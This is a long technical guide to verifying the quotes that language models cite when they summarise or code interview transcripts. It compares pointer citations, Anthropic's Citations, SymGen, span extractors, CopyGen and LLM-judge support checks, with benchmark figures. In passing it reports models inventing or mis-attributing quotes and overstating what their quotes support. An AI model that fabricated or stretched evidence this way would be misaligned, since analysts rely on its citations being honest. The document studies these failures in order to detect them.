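The type of field also mattered. In a second test, Usman used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled the required list of sentiments in all 20 trials, using details such as the ticket's priority and the number of earlier contacts to infer that the customer was "frustrated". But it never invented the required customer quote, writing "no quote available" instead. (The paper's abstract says the model did quote customers, but the paper's results contradict this.) Unlike a free-text field, a closed list allows a disclaimer only if the analyst adds one as an option. In an interview study, a disclaimer in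 the quote field would fail the verbatim check and alert the analyst to the missing evidence.

What the software does after such a failure also matters. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a system that fills in 53 items from each abstract of a case report on sarcoma, a type of cancer. The model can answer "unknown" or return an empty list, and it has to supply a supporting passage only if it gives an actual value. If an answer fails validation, the software sends it back with the error message, up to a total of three attempts. It records persistent failures separately from items that the abstract didn't mention. Interview analysts need the same distinction so that they don't mistake the model's failure to return a valid record for a finding that a nurse didn't mention pay. Retries carry a risk, though, because a model told that its quote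 was invalid may find some other sentence that passes. The error message should probably include a reminder that "unknown" is an acceptable answer.

A model that always answered "unknown" would never invent anything, so analysts must also count missed evidence. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for structured extraction, records a hallucination when the model gives a value but the correct answer is null, and an omission when the model leaves out a field that has a value in the source. An analyst could measure both errors in an interview study by hand-coding a few transcripts and including some plausible codes that nobody talked about. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of whether models decline to use software tools, has a design that would suit this test. It runs the same prompt with room for an explanation, then with the output cut off after the first line, and then with that line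 restricted to a closed list. Comparing the first two runs shows the effect of having to be brief, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the list.

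## Building quotes from pointers and copied spans

In most of the methods described so far, the model retypes a quote and software checks it afterwards. Alternatively, the model can indicate which passage to quote, and software can copy it directly from the source. This largely removes copying errors, but the model can still choose the wrong passage.

### Pointers to sentences and segments

The simplest method uses the segment IDs that the nurses' transcript already has. The model reads the numbered segments and writes a claim followed by a number:

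> Nurse A was not thinking of leaving. [4]

Software looks up segment 4 and displays its words and speaker under the claim. As long as the ID exists, the quote can't be fabricated or altered, and its caption can't name the wrong speaker unless the transcript has the wrong label. The schema ensures that the ID exists by allowing only IDs from a closed list, which leaves out 1 and 3 because they belong to the interviewer. The analyst can then delete the `quote` and `speaker` fields from the schema, since software supplies both.

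Deleting the quote field, though, leaves software with no retyped words to compare with the segment. If the model returns "[5]" instead of "[4]", the reader sees "I did look at other jobs, once" under a claim about Nurse A, and no string match will flag the error. One way to keep this check is to ask the model for the ID and the first few words of the passage. Software can compare those words with the segment and then display the source text.

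The analyst also has to decide how much text each number covers. If every sentence had its own number, the model could cite "I was tired, but my team kept me going" without the "Not leaving, no" before it. Numbering whole turns keeps the two sentences together, but a turn in a long interview can run to several paragraphs, which the reader then has to search for the evidence.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, measured how well models use sentence pointers. They numbered the sentences of long English and Chinese documents, asked 1,000 questions, and had the models follow each statement with pointers such as [6-8], meaning sentences 6 to 8. GPT-4o graded the results. Citation recall measures how fully the cited sentences support each statement (1, 0.5 or 0 points), and citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. F1 combines the two:

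F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model could score well by citing the whole document every time, so the researchers also reported the average length of a cited passage.

| Model | Citation F1 | Average cited passage | Answer score without citing | Answer score when citing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 tokens | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 132 tokens | 78.3 | 77.6 |
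| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 100 tokens | 60.2 | 52.1 |
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | 85 tokens | 67.6 | 71.7 |

The researchers made LongCite-8B by training a Llama 3.1 model on 44,600 answers with pointers. Its score without citing comes from a second Llama 3.1 model trained on the same answers with the pointers removed. The researchers also trained a similar pair from GLM-4-9B. When they read and compared that pair's answers, they found that the model trained without pointers tended to draw more on the beginning of a document. They suggest that the sentence numbers helped the other model keep track of which parts it had already covered. If this holds for interviews, pointers could make summaries more representative as well as easier to check.

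Models without this training generally gave worse answers when they had to cite at the same time. Adding the pointers to a finished answer avoids this, because the answer doesn't change. When GLM-4, another of the models tested, searched the whole document for evidence afterwards, its citation F1 fell from 65.4 to 57.3. The score rose to 65.8 when software first retrieved likely passages and GLM-4 picked sentences from those. But both methods write the claim before finding evidence for it, so they carry the same risk of rationalisation as other claim-first methods.

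People also judged the citations for the 50 questions from real users. They found 67.5% of GLM-4's citations relevant and 88.9% of LongCite-8B's, so even the better model cited an irrelevant passage about one time in nine. Current models probably do better. GPT-4o graded more harshly than people did, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to unclear pronouns in the cited sentences. Such pronouns are common in interviews. For example, "It changed twice in March" makes little sense without the question about the rota, so it would help to display the preceding turn too.

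### Anthropic's Citations feature

The software developer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with the name "deterministic quoting" for answers whose quotes software copies directly from the source. Willison notes that building such a system took sophisticated prompts and complex code. Anthropic's Citations feature now does much of that work for developers. Anthropic's *Citations*, the guide to the feature, describes the following process:

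1. **Input.** The developer supplies documents with citations switched on. Software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, but it leaves "custom content" documents in whatever blocks the developer chose. Anthropic recommends custom content for transcripts.
2. **Model output.** Claude writes an answer and marks its citations in an internal format.
3. **Insertion.** Software converts each mark into a location and a copy of the text at that location.

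If each turn in the nurses' transcript were a block, a citation of segment 4 would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "content_block_location",
  "cited_text": "Not leaving, no. I was tired, but my team kept me going.",
  "document_index": 0,
  "document_title": "Ward interview",
  "start_block_index": 3,
  "end_block_index": 4
}
```

Blocks are numbered from 0 and the end index is exclusive, so segment 4 is block 3. An analyst who mistook the 3 for a segment ID would credit the quote to the interviewer. Claude can read a document's title and context field but can't cite either, so the analyst could list each block's speaker in the context field to keep the names out of the quotes.

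In a May 2026 version of the guide, Anthropic guarantees that citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents", though a valid pointer can still lead to the wrong passage. Anthropic also states there that the feature was significantly more likely than prompting to cite the most relevant quotes. At launch, Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature increased "recall accuracy" by up to 15% and outperformed most custom implementations. Endex, a customer that makes software for financial firms, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. The announcement doesn't describe how either company measured its results, and Endex's figure combines invented sources with formatting errors.

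The main drawback for interview coding is that developers can't combine Citations with an enforced JSON schema. Claude inserts citations between pieces of text, which would break the JSON, so a request for both returns an error. Anthropic suggests asking for one line per field, such as "code: fatigue", and converting the lines into records. A prompt that asks only for JSON may produce few or no citations. Even with the line format, Anthropic doesn't guarantee that every field will have a value or a citation, so software has to check for both. An analyst who needs a closed list of codes may be better off using an ordinary schema and assigning their own segment IDs.

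### Placeholders that software fills in

A model can also leave a gap in its own sentence for software to fill. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, call this symbolically grounded generation, or SymGen. The model receives structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball game, and writes a placeholder wherever a value belongs. For example, it writes `{{ visitor.city }}`, and a parser replaces this with "Portland". With the nurses' transcript, the model might write:

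> When asked about leaving, Nurse A replied: "{{ segment_4.text }}"

If the model refers to a field that doesn't exist, the reader sees "undefined", which is at least easy to notice. In tests on biographies and basketball summaries, no more than 4% of outputs in any condition contained such a reference. Badly broken templates were rarer but worse, because the parser can't display any of the response.

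The researchers checked by hand whether the placeholders in 20 basketball summaries referred to the right fields. They did 99.8% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.5% with GPT-4. When values were instead found by searching the finished summaries and linked to matching fields, the links were right only 35% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 46% with GPT-4, because many fields in a basketball table contain the same number. Short interview answers have the same problem. If six people said "not really", a placeholder can identify which of them the model was quoting, while a search can't.

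The test used 2023 models and clearly labelled statistics, so the accuracy may not carry over to interviews. Finding the field for a team's city is much easier than finding the best passage about fatigue in an interview.

Sixty people then checked summaries for errors, some with the references displayed and some without. Each faulty summary had one swapped reference, so it showed a real number from the wrong field. With the references displayed, people took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident but were no better at detecting errors. Readers may therefore miss wrong pointers even when the references are displayed.

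The text around a placeholder can also be wrong, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the false claim "Nurse A plans to resign" could introduce an exact copy of segment 4. SymGen can help with numerical claims, though, because its placeholders can contain arithmetic, such as adding the scores from two quarters of a game. In an interview study, software could count the nurses whose interviews were given a particular code and insert the number, instead of relying on the model to judge whether "most nurses" is right.

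### Models that select spans

VerbatimRAG, an open-source system from the company KR Labs, builds its answers mainly from extracted text. In *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) used an early version to answer doctors' questions about hospital records. A model first labels each sentence of the record as relevant or irrelevant. A language model then drafts a template for the answer, and software inserts the relevant sentences word for word with their IDs.

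Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates can introduce errors of framing, and the paper's own example contains one. The template begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:", and below it software inserted three genuine sentences from the record. One of them is about the patient's wound healing well, which can't be a reason for the operation. Answers also had to be under 75 words, so a language model rewrote the longer ones, which were then no longer fully verbatim.

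The system also had difficulty selecting the right sentences. On the official test, 48% of the sentences it cited were ones annotators had marked as essential, and it cited 57% of all the essential sentences.

*ACL-Verbatim* applies the same approach to more than 114,000 papers on language technology. Its extractor is a small model that reads a question and a passage and labels every token as evidence or not. Software joins neighbouring evidence tokens into spans and copies them from the passage. Because the model doesn't generate text, it can't change the wording of a quote.

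The researchers compared it with language models that wrote out the relevant passages, whose output software still has to match to the source. They scored the overlap with the words that human annotators had highlighted:

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-Verbatim classifier | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, prompted for whole paragraphs | 39.4% | 57.4% | 46.7% |
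| Mistral Small, prompted for whole paragraphs | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |
| Zilliz Semantic Highlight | 47.0% | 22.1% | 30.1% |

The classifier had the best F1 even though it has only 150 million parameters and learned from Qwen's labels. It was also better at returning nothing. Of the 100 passages, 53 contained no relevant evidence, and the classifier returned nothing for 60, while Mistral returned nothing for only 35. But the classifier missed more than half of the highlighted words, which would be a serious fault in an interview study. The results are also weak evidence because the benchmark has only 20 questions, and the researchers annotated it themselves and could do little to measure how far they agreed.

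Some of its settings would need changing for interviews. The software drops spans shorter than ten characters, so it would lose an answer of "Never." It also merges spans up to 20 characters apart, which is safer than using an ellipsis because it keeps the words in between. If the classifier labels individual tokens, it could also start a span just after "Not" in "Not leaving, no". Selecting whole sentences avoids this.

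Kunerth (2026), in *Evaluating Extraction-Based RAG*, tested VerbatimRAG on questions that call for long answers. When given the correct passage, VerbatimRAG produced answers that overlapped with the reference answers as much as those of the strongest model trained for the task. When it had to find the passages itself, it did slightly worse than the strongest generative system because it couldn't compensate for poor search results by writing a better answer. Its answers were more faithful and concise than those of a strong generative system, but less complete and cohesive.

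Pure extraction also can't produce an interpretation. No segment of the nurses' transcript contains the theme "colleagues make up for poor management", so an extractor can return only the evidence for it. A person or a language model has to write the theme, and may get it wrong.

### How CopyGen decides what to copy

Copy-constrained decoding lets a model interpret in its own words and switch to copying when it quotes. GopherCite's constraint kept each quote verbatim, but a constraint like that doesn't determine where the quote should end. CopyGen is an add-on for open models that also tries to get the ending right. Zhang and colleagues (a different team from LongCite's) introduced it in *When Copying Is Hard*, the paper in which models had to return exact passages from scientific articles. It works like this:

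1. **Measure the grounding length.** Software finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output so far that also occurs in the source. If this run is shorter than five tokens, the model carries on writing normally.
2. **Decide whether to copy.** A small trained network makes this decision from the grounding length and the model's internal state.
3. **Propose a span.** Another small network predicts how many tokens to copy from the point in the source where the match ends. If the matching text occurs in several places, each place can supply a candidate.
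4. **Compute the source margin.** The model processes the proposed span, and software calculates Δ for each token:

   Δ = logit of the source token − highest logit of any other token

A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. If the margin Δ is positive, the model would have chosen the source token anyway. A third network adds a correction between −8 and 8 to the margin. Software then outputs the proposed tokens that come before the first one whose corrected margin is zero or less.

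Suppose a model quoting Nurse A has written "Not leaving, no. I was", and CopyGen proposes the rest of segment 4 plus the start of segment 5. Here are some made-up margins, leaving out the speaker labels and the tokens that pass easily:

| Source token | Δ | Correction | Corrected margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tired | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | Accept |
| my | −0.4 | +1.0 | 0.6 | Accept |
| going | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | Accept |
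| I (start of segment 5) | 0.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 | Reject |

The model scored another word, such as "the", slightly higher than "my". Without the correction, it would have departed from the source mid-quote. At the end of segment 4, it scored continuing to copy slightly higher than stopping, which would have attributed Nurse B's "I did look at other jobs" to Nurse A. Both errors, departing from the source within the span and copying past its end, tend to occur where Δ is close to zero.

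A fixed adjustment can't correct both errors, since one needs a higher margin and the other a lower one. Adding 1 to every margin raised the exact-match rate of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 58.0% to only 59.5% on the three tasks with real documents, while the learned correction raised it to 72.9%. When the researchers removed the correction but kept the rest of CopyGen, accuracy fell back to roughly the level of the unaided models.

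CopyGen doesn't guarantee a verbatim quote. The model generates at least the first few tokens itself. If the software rejects the whole proposal, the model generates one token with scores adjusted to favor or disfavor the source, and may produce a word that isn't in it.

### CopyGen's results

The benchmark has four tasks. Models had to extract clauses from company contracts into JSON, return passages from scientific articles, explain and reproduce pieces of code, and copy random strings that look like encryption keys. An answer counted only if it matched the target exactly, apart from minor differences in whitespace. The table gives the averages for three open models with four to eight billion parameters, with and without fine-tuning on each task:

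| Task | Unaided | CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7% | 23.6% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Scientific articles | 62.3% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Code | 76.9% | 82.7% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Random strings | 54.5% | 88.4% | 81.3% | 95.7% |
| Average | 51.9% | 70.3% | 91.3% | 95.2% |

CopyGen raised the average by 18 percentage points, a relative gain of about 35%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 39 points. In fine-tuned models, CopyGen added less than one point on each of the three real-document tasks, and most of its remaining benefit was on random strings. CopyGen alone did little for the contract scores, so the unaided models' main problem there seems to have been working out which text to return and in what form.

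CopyGen beat the other methods that reuse source text. A decoder that allowed only continuations found in the source averaged 51.6%, no better than the unaided models. That decoder scored zero on contracts, where the copied clauses had to sit inside JSON strings. A simple rule that always copied the longest matching continuation averaged 26.3%. CopyGen was much faster than normal generation because it can output a whole span at once.

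The researchers didn't test CopyGen on interviews, so it is harder to say how much it would help there. When they trained it on two of the real-document tasks and tested it on the third, Qwen3-8B kept nearly all of its gain on scientific articles but lost all of it on contracts. Interview quotes are also short. "Not leaving, no" is only about five tokens, so the model would have almost finished the quote before copying could begin.

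CopyGen needs access to a model's logits and internal states, so analysts can't add it to commercial services that hide them. Using a larger model may be easier. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 82.5% on its own, more than any of the three small models achieved with CopyGen alone.

### What each method guarantees

These guarantees cover where the words come from. Whether the chosen passage supports the claim is a separate question.

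| Method | What the model emits | What software inserts | What is guaranteed | What can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment IDs from a closed list | A claim and a number | The segment and its speaker | Genuine text with the transcript's own attribution | Wrong segment, false claim |
| Anthropic's Citations | An answer with citation marks | The cited text and its location | A valid location in a supplied document | Wrong passage, missing citation, false claim |
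| Symbolic references | Text with placeholders | The value of each field | Filled placeholders match the data | Wrong or undefined field, false text around it |
| Token classifier | A label for each token | The labelled spans | Genuine text | Missed evidence, irrelevant or badly cut spans |
| Extracted sentences in a template | Sentence labels and a template | The selected sentences | Genuine sentences, unless a model rewrites the answer | Irrelevant sentences, misleading template |
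| CopyGen | Ordinary tokens and copying decisions | The accepted part of each proposed span | Accepted spans occur in the source | Mistyped tokens outside those spans, wrong start or end, false claim |

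## Whether a genuine quote supports the claim

Suppose a summary of the nurses' interview contains this line:

> Nurses considered leaving because of the rota: "I did look at other jobs, once." (Nurse B, segment 5)

The quote passes every test described so far. The words are in segment 5, Nurse B spoke them, and software could have copied them from the transcript. But the quote doesn't support the claim's plural "nurses" or its stated cause, because Nurse B is one person and gave no reason for looking at other jobs.

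A string search can confirm that a quote is genuine, but it can't check whether the quote supports the claim, so that needs a separate test. A fabricated quote can also support a claim. For example, a model might invent the quote "We all thought about leaving because of that rota" to support the claim that staff considered leaving because of their rota. Fabricated quotes may often fit their claims better than real ones, since the model wrote them to fit.

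### Fourteen models and four clinical guidelines

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues measured how often models pass both tests. They sampled 74 subsections from four American guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions about each subsection: one factual, one about an invented patient, and one about how to discuss the options with a patient. For each of the 222 questions, a model selected the relevant guideline sections in advance, so all fourteen models in the study answered from the same text. The researchers prompted each model to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quote after each claim.

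The researchers then put every answer through four steps:

1. **Find the claims.** Software splits the answer into sentences, and a model picks out those that state something checkable. Each of these sentences counts as one claim, however many facts it contains.
2. **Check coverage.** Software checks whether the claim has a citation.
3. **Check the quote.** Software looks for the quote in the cited section, using the exact, normalised and elided tests.
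4. **Judge support.** An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, reads the question, the claim and its verbatim quotes. It decides whether the quotes support the claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradict it. The majority of three runs counts.

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, and 645 of them (98.0%) had at least one verbatim quote. According to the judge, the quotes fully supported 244 claims, partially supported 399 and did not support 2. Only 37.1% of the 658 claims therefore passed every test.

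Most of the missing evidence was in the sections that Opus had read. The researchers had a model search those sections for passages that would fully support the partially supported claims. It found them for 316 claims, which raised the number of fully supported claims to 560 of 658, or 85.1%. Opus had apparently based most of its claims on the guidelines but quoted too little of them. The 85.1% may be too high, because software confirmed that the recovered passages were genuine, but only the model that found them judged whether they were sufficient.

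Here are the results for eight of the fourteen models, as percentages of each model's claims:

| Model | Claims | With a citation | With a verbatim quote | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
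| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 631 | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

A verbatim check alone would have rated Opus and GPT-5.4 equally, although the share of claims fully supported by their quotes was twice as high for GPT-5.4 as for Opus. Most claims from the three lowest-ranked models failed before the support check. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, which left half of its claims without one. Haiku often added a summary with no citation, and 31% of its quotes failed the verbatim check.

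### The four shortfalls

When a quote supported a claim only partly or not at all, the judge also recorded which of four ways the claim fell short. The interview examples here are invented, and the shares are of all 3,145 such claims from the fourteen models.

| Shortfall | Quote | Claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | "I was tired." | The rota made the nurse tired. | 86.6% |
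| Inflated strength | "I might look elsewhere." | The nurse plans to look elsewhere. | 9.3% |
| Inflated scope | "The night staff are exhausted." | The staff are exhausted. | 3.7% |
| Association turned into cause | "I sleep worse in weeks when the rota changes." | Rota changes make the nurse sleep worse. | 0.4% |

In a typical unsupported addition, Opus wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin starting at 12 weeks. The quote recommended telling the patient about aspirin but did not mention a starting week.

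Models may invent causes more often than the tiny share for causes indicates, because the judge could use that label only if the quote mentioned an association. If the quote didn't mention causes, as in "I was tired", an invented cause counted as an unsupported addition. Each claim also got only one label, and overstatements took priority over additions. "Nurses considered leaving because of the rota" would probably count as inflated scope, so its invented cause wouldn't appear in the figures. An analyst who adopts this scheme for interviews should allow several labels per claim.

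Long claims were harder to support. The table compares Opus with GPT-5.4, counting only claims that had a verbatim quote:

| Length of claim | Opus 5: share of claims | Opus 5: fully supported | GPT-5.4: share of claims | GPT-5.4: fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 17% | 59.3% | 37% | 81.0% |
| 25–34 words | 31% | 42.6% | 34% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 52% | 28.1% | 29% | 72.1% |

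Opus wrote far more long sentences than GPT-5.4, but its quotes also fully supported its claims less often at every sentence length. Overall, Opus's quotes fully supported 38% of these claims, compared with 77% for GPT-5.4. If Opus had written GPT-5.4's mix of sentence lengths and kept its own success rate at each length, its figure would have been about 45%, so length explains only about a sixth of the gap. Opus quoted at least as much text per claim, but it seems to have included more details that its quotes didn't cover.

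The prompt was partly responsible because it specified "a SHORT verbatim passage". The researchers reran the models with one instruction changed to require a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes". The share of claims with full support rose for thirteen of the fourteen models, reaching 88.2% for GPT-5.4 and 54.0% for Opus, and quotes became 27% longer on average. The share fell from 13.2% to 8.3% for GPT-4.1 mini because it cited even fewer of its claims.

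Some of Opus's gain was probably luck. The researchers ran the original prompt three times, with results of 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, and compared the new prompt with the first run, which was the lowest. Measured against the average of the three, the gain is 13 percentage points rather than 17, which is still large for one instruction.

A general request for accuracy may not help. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that models' summaries of scientific abstracts were about twice as likely to contain overgeneralised conclusions when the prompt stressed accuracy as when the prompt was simple. *Verifiable by Construction* used a more specific instruction, which specified what the quote had to cover.

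### From guidelines to interviews

The conditions in *Verifiable by Construction* were favourable because a model had written the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained the answers. Models may do worse in an interview study, where some codes have no evidence at all.

The results also depend on the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts, and the paper reports their agreement with it as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

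κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The first annotator agreed with the judge on 64 of the 70 claims (0.914), and chance alone would have produced agreement of about 0.396, so κ is 0.518/0.604 = 0.86. The second annotator's κ with the judge was 0.81, and the two annotators' κ with each other was 0.85. The judge therefore agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

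Where the judge and the annotators differed, the judge was usually stricter. The annotators upgraded four or five of its 30 "partially supported" verdicts to full support and downgraded none of its 30 "fully supported" ones. If the same proportion applied to Opus, its 37.1% would rise to about 46%. A different judge could also lower it. DeepSeek found full support for 37.8% of Opus's claims with a verbatim quote, GPT-5 mini for 38.9% and Grok 4.3 for only 29.6%. GPT-5.4 stayed far ahead of Opus under all three judges, so its lead is more certain than either model's exact score.

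Support is also different from correctness. A quote from an outdated guideline can fully support bad advice, and Nurse B may misremember looking at other jobs. But the rota may really have been why Nurse B looked, even though nothing in the transcript establishes it.

Clinical recommendations contain doses, thresholds and patient groups, so careful readers can usually agree on whether a quote covers them. In interpretive coding, however, no single quote establishes a theme such as colleagues making up for poor management. An analyst who required a quote to fully support every theme would end up with a list of paraphrases. That requirement suits descriptive claims, such as who looked for another job, but a theme needs an argument that draws on many such claims.

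The percentages therefore don't apply to interviews, but some of the patterns probably do. A high verbatim rate is weak evidence that the quotes support the claims. Long claims need more evidence than models tend to quote, but a model can be asked to quote enough to support them.

### Entailment models and LLM judges

Checking support by hand takes too long when there are thousands of claims. One automatic option is an entailment model, a classifier that reads two texts and estimates whether the first establishes the second. For Nurse B's quote and the claim about the rota, it might give these made-up probabilities:

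| Verdict | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The quote establishes the claim | 0.12 |
| Neutral | The quote leaves the claim open | 0.85 |
| Contradiction | The quote rules the claim out | 0.03 |

Software accepts the claim if the probability of entailment is above a threshold. Many entailment models are small enough to run on an analyst's own computer, which is useful for confidential interviews. An LLM judge is usually larger and more expensive, but it can follow a definition of support, explain its verdict and take context into account. *Verifiable by Construction* let its judge use the clinical question to understand a claim but not as evidence for it. A judge checking claims about interviews should get the interviewer's question under the same restriction, because an answer like "Not leaving, no" is hard to interpret without it.

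Even good checkers make many mistakes. LLM-AggreFact, a standard benchmark, contains 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, each with a source text and a human label. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) reported 79.5% for a system they sell that combines three models, matching the best single model on the leaderboard. The system accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. Two of its component models were more lenient on their own, each accepting about 89% of supported claims and catching about 66% of unsupported ones.

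Suppose an analyst runs a checker with the combined system's error rates on 200 claims, 20 of which are unsupported. It would catch about 15 of the 20, but it would also flag about 33 of the 180 supported claims, so about two out of three flags would be false alarms. That is acceptable if a person reviews the flags, but not if software deletes every flagged claim. Interviews may also be harder to check than average, since the system caught only 58% and 73% of unsupported claims on the benchmark's two sets of dialogue summaries.

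LLM judges often reject good evidence. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, gave eight judges 624 pairs of claims and web sources from a report in which they had planted errors, including exaggerations and overgeneralisations. The judges rejected at least 86% of the altered claims, whatever the type of error, but also between 18% and 47% of the claims that the sources supported. More expensive judges weren't reliably better. The high detection rates may not apply to mistakes that a model makes naturally.

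Judges can be too strict or too lenient about overstated claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, a 2026 study of AI search, compared three judges with human annotators. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the criterion for overstatement more strictly. Grok 4.1 Fast was too lenient, missing 14 claims that the same annotator flagged, though it also flagged 6 that the annotator accepted.

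These differences can change a study's headline result. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran five checkers on the same cited answers to scientific questions. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Much of the increase came from false alarms. On a set of human-labelled claims, the strictest checker, an entailment model, accepted only 25% of the supported claims. The most lenient accepted 90% of them, but also nearly half of the unsupported ones.

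When the researchers compared three of the checkers on 300 citations, they found that 60 to 80% of the citations one checker flagged were acceptable to another. Yet the three were about equally good at ranking claims from least to most supported. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about where to draw the line, and an analyst can draw it using human labels:

1. Collect n claims that people have labelled unsupported, and sort the checker's support scores for them from lowest to highest.
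2. Choose the share of unsupported claims to catch, such as 90%, and calculate k = 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. Flag every new claim that scores no higher than the k-th score.

With 39 labelled claims, k is 36. If a new unsupported claim is of the same kind as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places when ranked with theirs. The chance that its score is no higher than the 36th-lowest labelled score is therefore at least 36/40, or 90%.

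The condition about the same kind of claim is important. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using claims paired with irrelevant passages from the same paper, which are easy to reject. That threshold caught only 37% of the harder cases, in which the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. An interview analyst should therefore set the threshold using unsupported claims that the model wrote, not claims paired with random quotes. Finding 39 such unsupported claims could mean checking several hundred claims by hand, which might be every claim in a small study.

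People also disagree about whether a text supports a claim. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 benchmark items and found that about 7% had the wrong label and 9% were ambiguous. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items moved one specialised checker from second place to fifth. The most common problem was missing context, such as a document that gives only part of a person's name. Interview quotes such as "It changed twice in March" have the same problem. The researchers also found that adding worked examples to the prompt improved eleven of twelve language models. A few borderline claims from the interview study, with the analyst's verdicts, would be sensible examples for a model that checks claims against interview quotes.

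### Splitting claims into parts

A checker may accept a long claim because most of it is right. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, a 2026 paper on claim splitting, describes this as a recurring error when a claim with several parts stays whole. Many systems therefore split each claim first, check each part, and accept the claim only if every part passes. The claim about the nurses has three parts:

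| Part | Does Nurse B's quote support it? |
|---|---|
| At least one nurse considered leaving. | Yes, on a generous reading of "I did look at other jobs, once" |
| More than one nurse considered leaving. | No |
| The rota was the reason. | No |

Splitting multi-sentence summaries of news articles into parts seems to have helped Hobbs and Hinson's system check them. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models caught 21 when it judged each summary whole. But the system accepted only 71% of supported claims from Wikipedia, compared with 88% for the same component model. Many of its errors there came from rejecting fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial detail missing.

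Errors also accumulate as a claim is split into more parts. If a checker correctly accepts each supported part 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will accept a fully supported claim with three parts 86% of the time and one with six parts 74% of the time. Finer splitting isn't always better, and the 2025 paper *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* reports that its effect varies between checkers.

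Each part also needs its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, had a Qwen model decide whether complex rumours from Twitter were true. It scored 0.56 out of 1 on whole claims. Given the parts of each claim, correct verdicts on them, and specific evidence for each part, it scored 0.63. Given the same verdicts but all the evidence repeated after every part, it scored 0.59, which was not clearly better than with whole claims. When another run of the model supplied the verdicts on the parts, repeated evidence reduced the score to 0.43. The result favours a format in which each short claim has its own quote, as in the prompt for the nurses' transcript, although judging rumours isn't the same as checking quotes.

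Splitting a claim can lose part of it. A model might divide the claim about the nurses into "a nurse considered leaving" and "the rota changed". Segment 5 supports the first part and segment 2 supports the second, so both pass, but the word "because" has disappeared. Checking the parts can't reveal this. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a system for legal answers, reports the same limitation. Two annotators with legal training checked 148 parts of its answers. About 80% of the parts the system flagged needed attention, and it flagged 87.5% of the parts that needed it. The 87.5% doesn't account for anything lost in the split.

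Such losses may be uncommon. Kartáč and colleagues found problems, mostly minor, in 11 of 120 splits of veterinary answers, and they found no omissions. But words such as "because", "most" and "only" express relations between facts, and a list of separate facts can easily leave them out, so it is worth checking the original claim for these words after checking the parts.

### Repairing an unsupported claim

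An analyst can fix a mismatch by changing the claim or the evidence:

| Repair | Claim and quote before | Claim and quote after |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | Nurses considered leaving because of the rota: "I did look at other jobs, once." | Nurse B once looked at other jobs: "I did look at other jobs, once." |
| Widen the quote | Nurse A was tired but not thinking of leaving: "I was tired" | The same claim: "Not leaving, no. I was tired" |
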